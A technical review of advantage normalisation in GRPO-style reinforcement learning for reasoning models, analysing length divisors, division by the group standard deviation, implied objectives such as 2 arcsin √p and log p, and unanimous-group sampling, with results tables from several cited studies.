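Per-response averaging creates length bias. The gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long response normally contributes more terms than a short one. Dividing by the number of terms changes the direction of the expected update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, mistakenly recommends per-response averaging as a cure for length bias, because it seems fair to count every response equally. The guide cites Dr. GRPO in support, but Dr. GRPO removed per-response averaging.

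The weights in a loss may depend on whether a response is correct, but they must be the same for all correct responses to a prompt and the same for all wrong ones. Summed over all correct responses, π ∇log π equals ∇p, the gradient of the probability of a correct response. Summed over all wrong responses, it equals −∇p. If a loss multiplies every correct response by a and every wrong one by −b, the expected update is therefore (a + b)∇p, which has the right direction.

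**A fixed constant.** Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor meets this condition exactly, and changing its value only changes the size of the update.

DAPO divides by the number of tokens in the whole group. In a large group, one response hardly changes that total, so the rule is close to dividing by a constant for each prompt. In a small group, some of the old preference remains. If a group contains only the correct response and one wrong response from the example above, the total is 500 tokens when the wrong response is short and 1,400 when it is long, so the short one gets 2.8 times the push. In a group of 16, the other fifteen responses supply most of the total, and the difference is only a little over 10%.

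Dividing by the group's total token count also reweights prompts. If responses average 500 tokens for one prompt and 2,000 for another, the second prompt gets a quarter of the first prompt's weight. Dividing by the total for the whole batch avoids this because all prompts then share one divisor.

**Separate averages.** Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, average over all tokens of the correct responses and over all tokens of the wrong ones, then weight the two averages by the number of responses in each set. A correct response's advantage is in effect divided by T₊, the mean length of the correct responses in the group, and a wrong one's by T₋, the mean length of the wrong ones. For large groups and without σ, the expected update is

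[ (1 − p)/T₊ + p/T₋ ] × ∇p

The direction is right, and prompts with short responses get more weight. The rule works less well when few responses are correct. If only one is correct, T₊ is that response's length, and the preference for short correct answers returns in full.

The rules also differ in noise. Suppose each token adds an independent random error of the same size to the gradient. With equal token weights, the error variance from a response grows in proportion to its length, so a 1,000-token response adds ten times as much variance as a 100-token one. With the length divisor, the variance shrinks in proportion to length, so the 100-token response adds ten times as much as the 1,000-token one. Which rule is less noisy overall depends on how much the lengths vary and which responses carry useful information.

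| Averaging rule | Preference within a prompt | Weight across prompts | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per response (GRPO) | Short correct and long wrong responses | Higher where responses are short | Very short responses |
| Group total (DAPO) | Same as GRPO in small groups, fading as groups grow | Higher where responses are short | Long responses |
| Fixed constant (Dr. GRPO) | None | Independent of length | Long responses |
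| Separate averages (Balanced Aggregation) | None in large groups; same as GRPO for a lone correct or wrong response | Higher where responses are short | Long responses within each set |

### Tests of the averaging rules

Nohara and colleagues compared per-response averaging with the group total on two models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a larger model to write long chains of reasoning, trained stably with both. Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained unstably with per-response averaging, and its wrong responses became much longer than its correct ones.

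In the first ten training steps, response lengths within a prompt varied more on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where the standard deviation was 1.10 times the mean, than on the distilled model, where it was 0.45 times the mean. Dividing by length has a larger effect when lengths vary more, because responses to the same prompt then get very different weights. DRPO, a different algorithm that also averages over the tokens of each response, showed the same instability on the same model, which makes it more likely that per-response averaging is the cause.

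In the same paper, Nohara and colleagues also failed to replicate the shortening effect of GFPO, a method that trains only on selected responses from each group. They sampled 16 responses and kept the eight shortest, but the model's responses became longer than with ordinary DAPO. Their explanation is that discarding long responses also discards long wrong ones, so training no longer penalises those. The length divisor only weakens this penalty.

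Huang and colleagues compared three averaging rules more systematically, leaving everything else in DAPO unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. Each run lasted 500 steps and used groups of 16 responses. The table gives peak accuracy, then accuracy at the last step, both in percent and averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark.

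| Training set and model | Per response | Group total | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8, then 34.5 | 36.0, then 33.6 | 36.3, then 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5, then 44.8 | 48.8, then 43.6 | 49.3, then 47.0 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1, then 31.7 | 35.4, then 32.9 | 34.2, then 33.2 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1, then 46.1 | 48.4, then 43.5 | 48.8, then 46.4 |
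| Mean of the four | 41.9, then 39.3 | 42.1, then 38.4 | 42.2, then 40.2 |

The rules reach almost the same peak scores, but their final scores differ more. Separate averages have the highest final score in three of the four settings, and the group total loses the most accuracy between its peak and the end of training. Switching rules would therefore gain a developer very little if they keep the best checkpoint, but might gain them a point or two if they keep the last one.

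Huang and colleagues explain the results by arguing that per-response averaging should do badly when response lengths vary a lot, and that the group total should do badly when wrong responses are much longer than correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had more variation in length and Qwen3-1.7B generally had the larger gap between wrong and correct responses, which fits the peak scores on DAPO-17k. But on Polaris the group total had the higher peak with Qwen3-1.7B as well, and on DAPO-17k the group total had the lower final score with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The explanation remains a reasonable guess because only two models were tested.

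They say the group total has a bias, which they call sign-length coupling. If wrong responses are longer, more tokens carry a negative advantage than a positive one, so the wrong responses get more weight in total than the correct ones. As evidence, they show that the training loss stays well above zero with the group total but close to zero with the other two rules.

The loss would do this even if the update were perfectly unbiased. Take the group of eight from the first section, with two correct responses at an advantage of +1.73 and six wrong ones at −0.58, and suppose the correct ones have 200 tokens and the wrong ones 400. At the first update, the group-total loss is

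−(2 × 1.73 × 200 − 6 × 0.58 × 400) / 2,800 ≈ 0.25

while per-response averaging gives exactly zero, because the advantages cancel. Yet the true policy gradient also sums over tokens, so long wrong responses contribute more terms to it as well. By the test in the previous section, the coupling isn't a hidden objective. It can still make training noisier. With more negative weights than positive ones, a batch mostly lowers the probability of whatever tokens the model happened to sample. This averages out over all the tokens it could have sampled, but a single batch contains only some of them. Extra noise of this kind would fit the unstable final scores.

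Removing the divisor from GSPO had a much larger effect. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* does this with LUSPO, which multiplies each response's term by |o|. This cancels the factor 1/|o| in GSPO's gradient, so the weight of each token in the group doesn't depend on response length. The paper compares GSPO and LUSPO on a text-only base model with 7 billion parameters and on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion.

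| Model | Loss | Average length | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 tokens | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 tokens | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 tokens | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 tokens | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Here removing the divisor made responses longer, whereas in the experiments with Dr. GRPO it made wrong answers shorter. Both results are compatible with the derivation, since the divisor shortens correct responses and lengthens wrong ones. According to the paper, responses grew longer here because GSPO clips whole responses and in practice clips more wrong ones than correct ones, so the divisor had mainly been shortening correct answers.

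The accuracy gains are harder to interpret, since the LUSPO models wrote 51% and 63% more tokens and may have scored higher because they had more room to reason. The paper treats faster growth in length as a sign of better ability, but Nohara and colleagues' results suggest that this holds only up to a point.

The paper also trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on a set of mixed science questions. Its responses became steadily shorter with GSPO and longer with GRPO under otherwise identical settings. LUSPO prevented the shortening and averaged 45.6% over six benchmarks, against 43.6% for GSPO and 44.0% for GRPO, though GRPO scored higher than LUSPO on two of them. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training set made responses grow longer with GSPO too, so the training data can override the effect of the loss on length.

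### Do the two pressures cancel?

If the divisor shortens correct answers and lengthens wrong ones, the effects might offset each other. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that in GRPO the contributions of correct and wrong responses to a single update are "generally balanced", and that the length bias therefore has little effect on training. The advantages in a group do add up to zero, but whether the effects on length cancel depends on how the model controls length.

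Suppose one parameter makes all long responses more likely, correct or wrong, by multiplying each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its length. Its expected update under the length divisor is

p(1 − p) × (mean length) × ( mean of 1/|o| over wrong responses − mean of 1/|o| over correct ones )

If correct and wrong responses have the same distribution of lengths, this is zero, and the objection is right. In the three-response example, 1/|o| averages 0.0055 for wrong responses and 0.0025 for the correct one, so the parameter goes up. Without the divisor, the update would be p(1 − p) times the difference in mean length between correct and wrong responses, which is 400 − 550 = −150 tokens, so the parameter would go down. A few very short wrong responses can reverse the direction because they greatly raise the average of 1/|o|.

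Suppose instead that the model can adjust the lengths of its correct and wrong responses separately. The divisor then shortens the correct responses and lengthens the wrong ones, and the overall average depends on which are more common. If both kinds start with the same distribution of lengths, the average rises when the pass rate is below one half and falls when it is above. At a pass rate of exactly one half, the average stays the same while wrong responses get longer and correct ones get shorter, so a plot of overall length would not show either change.

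A real model is probably somewhere between these cases. It can't predict with certainty whether an answer will be wrong, but it often has some indication, such as the difficulty of the question.

Xiao and colleagues found a pattern matching the second case. They divided their geometry problems by how often the model solved them in eight attempts. Training only on the hard problems made responses significantly longer and accuracy only marginally better, while training only on the easy ones made responses shorter and improved accuracy. They attribute this to the length divisor, since hard problems produce more wrong responses. But hard problems may also need more reasoning, and the experiment varied the problems but not the loss. A run on the hard problems without the divisor would have separated these explanations.

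Training on only one kind of response is a stricter test of whether balance matters, because the opposite pressure is absent and the divisor should have its largest effect. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) computed advantages as usual, then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on only the correct responses or only the wrong ones. They repeated both runs with Liu and colleagues' unbiased variant.

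| Responses used in training | Loss | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Points lost on AIME 2024 with an 8,192-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong only | GRPO | 34.95% | 68.77% | 5.26 |
| Wrong only | Unbiased variant | 33.18% | 68.34% | 4.90 |
| Correct only | GRPO | 34.01% | 69.48% | 3.75 |
| Correct only | Unbiased variant | 33.65% | 68.73% | 3.70 |

Accuracy changed by less than two points and was slightly lower without the divisor. The last column is an indirect sign of length, because a model that relies on long answers loses more when a limit cuts them off. Models trained on wrong responses lost more than those trained on correct ones, as the derivation predicts, but this difference remained after the bias was removed, so the divisor accounts for little of it here.

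This is the best evidence for the objection, but it comes from a single small model, the same distilled model on which Nohara and colleagues found little variation in length within a prompt and stable training under both averaging rules. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where length varied more than twice as much, per-response averaging caused problems. The effect of the divisor probably depends more on the starting model than on the method's name, and a base model whose answers range from a few words to several thousand tokens is most at risk.

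These comparisons don't show what happens in the largest training runs. The ones that change only the averaging rule in a GRPO-style loss go up to 7 billion parameters, and the 30-billion-parameter comparison concerns GSPO. DeepSeek dropped σ but kept the length divisor in its much larger V3.2 model, so a large run can evidently succeed with the divisor. Without a matching run that omits it, nobody can tell how much the divisor affected the length of that model's responses.

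## Easy and hard prompts: dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO also divides by the group standard deviation σ. All responses in a group share the same σ, so this division can't favour one correct answer over another. But σ differs between prompts. It is largest when the model gets half its answers right and shrinks as the model gets closer to always succeeding or always failing. Dividing by σ therefore changes how much each prompt counts.

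### The arcsine objective

Set aside the length divisor, and take the first update after sampling with rewards of 1 and 0. In a very large group, the mean reward is p and σ is √(p(1−p)). The expected update on one prompt is then

E [ (R − p)/√(p(1−p)) × ∇log π(o | q) ] = ∇p / √(p(1−p))

because the p in the numerator is a baseline and E[R ∇log π] equals ∇p. The implied objective is a function of p whose derivative is 1/√(p(1−p)). The derivative of arcsin x is 1/√(1−x²) and that of √p is 1/(2√p), so the chain rule gives

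d/dp [ 2 arcsin √p ] = 2 × 1/√(1−p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1−p))

GRPO therefore climbs the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts. Both Davis and Recht and Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive this result.

Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the weight of a small gain in pass rate p by 4.6 at p = 0.05, by 2 at p = 0.5, and by 4.6 at p = 0.95. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% adds 0.083 to the effective objective, while raising one from 50% to 51% adds only 0.020, although both add one percentage point to the stated objective.

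Bay and Yearick note that statisticians have long used the same function, 2 arcsin √p, to stabilise the variance of a measured proportion. A pass rate p measured from 100 responses has a standard error of 0.022 at p = 0.05 and 0.05 at p = 0.5. The standard error of 2 arcsin √p is about 0.1 in both cases. In effect, GRPO measures progress on each prompt in units of that prompt's sampling noise.

### The exact update from one group

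Real groups contain perhaps 8 or 16 responses, so the large-group formula is only approximate. Bay and Yearick prove an exact result for a single group of any size. Let k be the number of correct responses among the G in the group, with 0 < k < G. Let g₊ and g₋ be the averages of ∇log π over the correct and wrong responses, respectively.

Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ, and each wrong one has an advantage of −(k/G)/σ. The k correct responses contribute k × (G−k)/(Gσ) × g₊ in total, and the G−k wrong ones contribute −(G−k) × k/(Gσ) × g₋. Dividing the sum by G gives

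update = k(G−k)/(G²σ) × (g₊ − g₋)

For right-or-wrong rewards, k(G−k)/G² is σ², so

with the division: update = σ × (g₊ − g₋)

without the division: update = σ² × (g₊ − g₋)

The direction is the same in both cases, and the division changes only the size of the update. These are the factors for a group of eight:

| Correct responses | Factor with the division (σ) | Compared with an even split | Factor without it (σ²) | Compared with an even split |
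|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 66% | 0.109 | 44% |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 87% | 0.188 | 75% |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 97% | 0.234 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 100% | 0.250 | 100% |

GRPO divides by σ, which is small for hard prompts. This increases their relative weight but does not make them dominate the update, because evenly split prompts still have the largest factor in the table. In a group of eight with one correct response, that response gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct response in an even split. But the seven wrong responses each get only −0.38. The division raises the group's factor from 44% to 66% of the even split's.

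The weight of 4.6 at p = 0.05 fits with this because it multiplies ∇p, which is small on hard prompts. For very large groups, ∇p equals p(1−p) × (g₊ − g₋). At p = 0.05, the factor p(1−p) is 0.0475, or 19% of its value at p = 0.5. Multiplying by the weight raises it to 0.218, which is 44% of the weighted value at p = 0.5.

These comparisons assume that g₊ − g₋ is about equally large for every prompt, which may not be true of a real model. An average over one correct response is also much noisier than an average over four. If each response's gradient has independent noise of equal variance, dividing by the standard deviation makes every mixed group contribute the same noise variance. A group with one correct response then contributes 66% of an even split's signal with the same noise variance, whereas without the division it contributes 44% of each.

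Such lopsided groups are common. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) tracked groups of eight over 60 training steps of a multimodal model. Among the groups with any signal, 31% to 44% had exactly one or seven correct responses. With right-or-wrong rewards, these groups have a σ of 0.331, which is the lowest nonzero value possible in a group of eight but only a third below the maximum of 0.5. The paper nevertheless describes their variance as extremely small and attributes unstable training to it.

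### Small groups weaken the preference

This lower limit on σ also restricts how strongly GRPO can favour hard prompts. For any group size, the exact weight on ∇p is the average of σ over possible groups, divided by p(1−p). As p approaches 0 or 1, this weight approaches √(G−1), whereas the large-group formula grows without bound.

| Group size | Weight at p = 0.05 or 0.95 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Ratio |
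|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 2.47 | 1.86 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 3.27 | 1.93 | 1.69 |
| 64 | 4.34 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Very large | 4.59 | 2.00 | 2.29 |

Without the division, the weight is (G−1)/G for every prompt, so the ratio is always 1.

With groups of four, dividing by σ barely changes the balance between prompts. With groups of eight, even a prompt the model almost never solves gets at most 1.43 times the weight of one it solves half the time. The arcsine objective describes GRPO well with groups of 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*, but poorly with very small groups. Implementations also add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that increasing this constant moves the implied objective back towards the plain pass rate.

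### How much of the gradient moves

The effect on a training run also depends on how many of its prompts are very easy or very hard. Bay and Yearick estimated this for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. For each problem, Big-Math gives the share of 64 attempts that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B got right. The model failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and got every attempt right on 7.2%.

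In one estimate, each problem with pass rate p has a gradient of size √(p(1−p)) with division by the standard deviation and p(1−p) without it. Problems with a pass rate below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total gradient size without the division and 24.7% with it. The share from problems with pass rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. The estimate applies to very large groups and assumes that g₊ − g₋ has the same size for every problem. The increase from 13.9% to 24.7% combines very easy and very hard problems, so the extra weight doesn't all go to hard ones.

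Bay and Yearick then simulated 150 steps of training on 6,000 prompts, using groups of eight and starting pass rates drawn from Big-Math. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the gradient on extreme prompts from 14.3% to 17.0%. This shift is much smaller than in the large-group calculation, as the table above would suggest. The quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

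The simulation gave each prompt a single adjustable number, its own logit, instead of training a language model. Progress on one prompt therefore couldn't help or hurt another, although it can in a real model.

Part of the gap between 0.99 and 0.88 may also come from step size. Since σ is never above one half, dividing by it at least doubles every update, and Bay and Yearick don't mention adjusting the learning rate for this. With a single logit, very large groups and equal learning rates, raising a pass rate from 5% to 50% takes 3.0 times as many steps without the division. Doubling the learning rate of the undivided version, so that both versions make equal updates when half the answers are correct, reduces the ratio to 1.5. Dividing by σ does favor hard prompts in this setting, but a comparison at equal learning rates exaggerates the effect.

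### Is the weighting a fault?

Liu and colleagues call the effect a question-level difficulty bias and treat it as a mistake in the loss. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning often normalises advantages, but usually over a whole batch. A batch-wide divisor is the same for every prompt, so it changes the size of the update but not the relative weight of the prompts. Maximising expected reward does not require a separate divisor for each prompt.

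This is a correct description of the loss, but it doesn't show that the result is worse. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform to the plain pass rate, but they still expect the best choice to vary by task. Bay and Yearick similarly call the division a modelling choice that can help with hard prompts but reduces alignment with raw accuracy.

The noise calculation above gives an efficiency argument against dividing by σ. If every prompt carries equally useful information, the best way to combine noisy estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to derive an ideal factor proportional to p(1−p), which is the factor GRPO has without σ. Dividing by σ gives more influence to the prompts with the noisiest estimates.

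The premise of equal information may be false. A model may have little left to learn from a problem it already solves nine times in ten, while a first success on a hard problem may reveal a method that works elsewhere. A factor of p(1−p)³ focuses strongly on hard problems. Decugis and colleagues calculate that, for a model with an average pass rate of 0.5, this focus helps only if those problems carry at least 2.25 times as much signal as the average problem.

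Their experiments suggest that the answer depends on the model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 25,000 competitive programming problems. For the smaller model, a factor of p(1−p)², which peaks at a pass rate of one third, raised pass@k (the chance that at least one of k responses is correct) by 5% over GRPO. For the larger model, the medium-difficulty factor p(1−p) fitted better. They conclude that training should focus on hard problems early and move towards medium ones as the model improves.

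That advice supports extra weight on hard prompts, but GRPO's division by σ also raises the weight of prompts that the model already solves 95% of the time. This would make sense for a developer who cares about reliability, since going from 95% to 97.5% halves the failures, but it doesn't help one who wants the model to solve new problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that the extra weight on easy prompts contributes to a loss of variety in GRPO-trained models when the training data contains many such prompts, but it doesn't test this.

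### Choosing the weight on purpose

Designers can pick a transform by choosing the divisor for the centred reward. The table gives the weight on a small gain in pass rate for large groups, then the exact factor on g₊ − g₋ for a group of eight.

| Divisor | Implied objective | Weight at p = 0.05 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.95 | Factor, 1 of 8 correct | Factor, 4 of 8 | Factor, 7 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
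| None | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.109 |
| σ | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 | 0.331 | 0.500 | 0.331 |
| Group mean | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| σ² | log(p/(1−p)) | 21 | 4 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

**The logarithm.** With MaxRL's divisor, the group mean, hard prompts really do have the largest factor, and easy ones have the smallest. The case for it in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* starts from supervised learning, where a model with a known correct label usually learns by maximising the logarithm of that label's probability. If a checker can identify correct answers, the argument goes, the logarithm is the natural objective there too, and the expected reward is only a first approximation to it. The approximation comes from the series

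log p = −(1−p) − (1−p)²/2 − (1−p)³/3 − …

The probability that k responses are all wrong is (1−p)ᵏ. Maximising the logarithm of p therefore maximises pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 and so on, while the expected reward includes only pass@1.

A finite group cuts the series short, so with eight responses MaxRL's weight at p = 0.05 is 6.0 instead of 20. With 64 responses, it is 19.2. Larger groups therefore change MaxRL's objective as well as reducing noise. The estimator has an exact objective for each group size, and *RL2ML* (2026) constructs a wider family of objectives with the same property.

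Davis and Recht dispute the analogy with supervised learning because, in their view, the logarithm has a natural interpretation as maximum likelihood only when a prompt has a single correct answer. MaxRL handles mathematics problems by treating the final answer as the label and the reasoning as a hidden intermediate step, so many different solutions can lead to one correct label. This works when the answer is a number but is less convincing for programs or proofs, where the output itself can take many correct forms. For those tasks, the logarithm has to be justified by its results.

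MaxRL's inventors trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with groups of 16. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO when each model gave one answer per problem, and the difference was larger with many answers per problem. MaxRL's pass@k was higher than that of both the base model and the GRPO model in seven of eight comparisons, whereas GRPO lost coverage at large k. Because both methods involve a division, this comparison shows the benefit of one transform over another, but it can't show whether GRPO would improve without dividing by σ.

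The same researchers also trained an image classifier on ImageNet, where they could compute the logarithmic objective exactly. Training on the expected reward made little progress from low initial pass rates, even with many samples per image. MaxRL came close to the exact method when it had enough samples. This experiment is the clearest case for reweighting, because almost every prompt starts out hard.

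*ANCORA* (2026), a self-play method for reasoning tasks, also divides by the group mean. Its modest justification is that this choice matches the logarithmic objective. Early runs, which were not a controlled comparison, showed no large or consistent difference in final performance between dividing by the mean and dividing by σ.

Davis and Recht show that dividing by the variance σ² leads to an objective close to the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). All mixed groups then have the same factor. Under the log-odds, a rise in p from 5% to 10% counts as much as one from 90% to 95%, and each counts 3.7 times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. They offer this as an example and don't recommend it.

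They also give a recipe for other transforms, which works for any smooth function h of the pass rate. For a response in a group where s of the other G−1 responses are correct, the recipe sets the gap between its weight if correct and its weight if wrong to h′(s/(G−1)). As the group grows, the implied objective approaches h. Subtracting the leave-one-out mean is the simplest case, since the gap is always 1 and h is the pass rate itself.

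### Experiments that remove only σ

The Dr. GRPO experiments in the previous section removed the length divisor and σ together. A few other studies on language models isolate the effect of σ, at least approximately.

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained OLMo-2 1B, an open base model, on GSM8K with groups of eight responses. One variant replaced the length divisor with a constant, and another, Dr. GRPO, also dropped σ. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds, against 52.6% for a standard GRPO run. Across the four modified losses, including MaxRL's, the two-seed averages ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%. The two seeds of a single variant differed by up to 1.8 points, and two seeds are too few to rank the variants. Hou concludes that the choice of normalisation matters little at this scale.

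The runs were also short. At 32 questions per step, 80 steps cover only 40% of one pass through the 6,400 training questions. In the earlier GSM8K experiment, MaxRL's advantage over GRPO appeared only after about 30 full passes through the data. Hou's result is therefore weak evidence about long runs.

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, compared normalising advantages within each group, normalising them within each minibatch, and doing neither. Benchmark performance and growth in response length didn't differ significantly, and Mistral chose minibatch normalisation for its experiments. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) likewise found that dividing by the standard deviation has little effect when rewards are sparse and noise-free.

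Two studies found larger differences. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 85% without dividing by the standard deviation and 60% with it. The 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the division, averaging 86% compared with 84% without it.

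Difficulty weighting probably doesn't explain the 25-point gap. The paper describes training with larger groups at first and groups of four afterwards. If the comparison followed that schedule, the weights of easy, medium and hard prompts differed by only a few percent for most of the run. Instability in one of the small model's runs would explain the gap better, and would also fit the gap's absence in the larger model.

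*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports results for language-model agents trained on long tasks. Removing the division by σ raised the success rate from 49.5% to 52.6% in a pair of runs with the same seed, and by 13.8 or 15.0 points in other comparisons. Every comparison favours removal, but the gain varies so much with the choice of baseline run that the results are weak evidence of its size.

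*Part I* (2025), a study of common techniques in reinforcement learning for reasoning, recommends subtracting the group's mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which removes the difference in weight between easy and hard prompts in that batch. The paper attributes the benefit mainly to smaller gradients, which prevent excessively large updates. If so, some of the gain from removing σ from GRPO could come from smaller steps, and a lower learning rate might achieve that part of the gain too.

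None of these studies reports how pass rates changed separately for easy, medium and hard prompts. The formulas predict that accuracy will rise on hard prompts and fall on medium ones, which can leave the average unchanged. Bay and Yearick propose the missing experiment, a full language-model training run that records gradient size at each difficulty level for several group sizes.

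## Small groups and discarded groups

Group size also determines how often a prompt contributes anything to training, since a unanimous group gives no update. The probability that all G responses are correct or all are wrong is

p^G + (1−p)^G

For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, the probability that all eight responses get the same reward is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. At a pass rate of 0.01 it is 0.92, so more than nine groups in ten contribute nothing.

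Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the pass rates in Big-Math and found that 44% of groups would be unanimous at G = 8. The share falls slowly as groups get larger, from 59% at G = 4 to 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. No group size would bring it below 11.2%, the share of problems that the model always or never solved. In the same paper's simulated training run, the unanimous share rose towards 100% as more prompts reached a pass rate near 1.

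DAPO's dynamic sampling rule replaces unanimous groups with mixed groups from other prompts. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, uses a version of this rule. For each place in the batch, it draws 12 candidate prompts and samples 16 responses to each, or 192 in all. It then fills as many places as it can with mixed groups and leaves the rest empty. The code checks the rewards before it computes the log-probabilities for the update, so a discarded group uses generation time but little else.

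### The claim that the advantage is biased

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the advantages in mixed groups are systematically wrong. They compare the usual advantage, without the division by σ, with a true advantage that subtracts the pass rate p, rather than the group mean, from the reward.

Suppose a model with a pass rate of 0.1 answers a prompt in 10,000 groups of eight. About 8,000 of its 80,000 responses are correct. About 4,305 groups are entirely wrong and almost none are entirely correct, so all 8,000 correct responses fall in the other 5,695 groups, which contain 45,560 responses. The average group mean among the mixed groups is therefore 8,000/45,560 ≈ 0.176, although the pass rate is 0.1. In general, it is

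(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1−p)^G)

The baseline is too high by 0.076 on average, so the advantages are too low by the same amount. In this example, the baseline is too high in every mixed group, because at least one correct response makes the group's mean at least 1/8, which is above the pass rate. For pass rates above one half, the baseline is too low on average, so the advantages are too high. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learns too little from hard prompts and exploits easy ones too much.

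They also looked for the effect in data. They took 50 prompts from the MATH training set for which Qwen3-4B-Base had given exactly one correct response in eight, then sampled 128 responses to each. On 24 of the prompts, fewer than 16 of the 128 were correct, so the original group mean of 1/8 was too high. On DAPO-Math-17k, the same was true of 15 of 50 prompts. In both sets, the group mean was not too high for most prompts. The theorem concerns one prompt with a fixed pass rate, while this sample also includes easier prompts that happened to get only one correct response.

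### The error disappears when all groups count

The arithmetic for mixed groups is correct, but the expected update also depends on how often correct and wrong responses end up in mixed groups. With p = 0.1, a correct response is almost always in a mixed group, because the other seven responses are almost never all correct. A wrong response is in one only if at least one of the other seven is correct, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.522.

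| Response | True advantage | Average advantage in mixed groups | Chance of being in a mixed group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.7875 | 1.000 | 0.7875 |
| Wrong | −0.1 | −0.1677 | 0.522 | −0.0875 |

Both products are exactly 7/8 of the true advantage. Wrong responses in mixed groups get too large a penalty, but 48% of wrong responses get no penalty, and the two effects cancel.

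The same holds for any pass rate and group size. Unanimous groups add zero to the update, so

average update over all groups = P(mixed) × average update over mixed groups

If the loss doesn't divide by σ or length, the left side is ((G−1)/G) × ∇p by the leave-one-out identity. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the same factor for a baseline that includes the response's own reward. The factor is the same for every prompt, so the update passes the test for a hidden objective.

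The conditional bias is therefore real, but it doesn't bias training, because the updates are still correct on average across all groups. They are noisy on hard prompts, though. At p = 0.01 and G = 8, 92% of groups produce no update, and the average update from the remaining 8% is more than eleven times the true gradient.

An earlier version of the paper by Yang and colleagues called the advantage "inherently biased" and concluded that it is unbiased only at a pass rate of one half. That version did state that its analysis covered only mixed groups and that this restriction leaves the training run unchanged. The current version has the same title, but its conclusion claims only a conditional bias within mixed groups, and its proof states that the average error is zero without the restriction.

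Yang and colleagues extend the analysis to advantages divided by σ. With this scaling, a correct response's advantage is at most √(G−1), or 2.65 in a group of eight, while the large-group value at p = 0.01 is 9.95. The gap changes the expected update, but it is the small-group effect from the previous section rather than a separate bias.

### Replacing a group with a new prompt or the same one

Dynamic sampling changes which groups fill the batch, but it doesn't turn the conditional bias into a real one as long as it replaces discarded groups with groups from new prompts.

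Suppose half the candidate prompts are hard, with a pass rate of 0.1, and half are medium, with a pass rate of 0.5. In groups of eight, the chance of a mixed group is 0.570 for a hard prompt and 0.992 for a medium one, so hard prompts fill only 36.5% of the batch once unanimous groups are discarded. But the average update from a mixed group is 0.875/0.570 = 1.54 times ∇p for a hard prompt and 0.875/0.992 = 0.88 times ∇p for a medium one. Multiplying each coefficient by that kind of prompt's share of the batch gives 0.365 × 1.54 ≈ 0.56 for hard prompts and 0.635 × 0.88 ≈ 0.56 for medium ones. Discarding unanimous groups therefore leaves the relative weight of the two kinds of prompt unchanged and makes the whole update 1.28 times as large.

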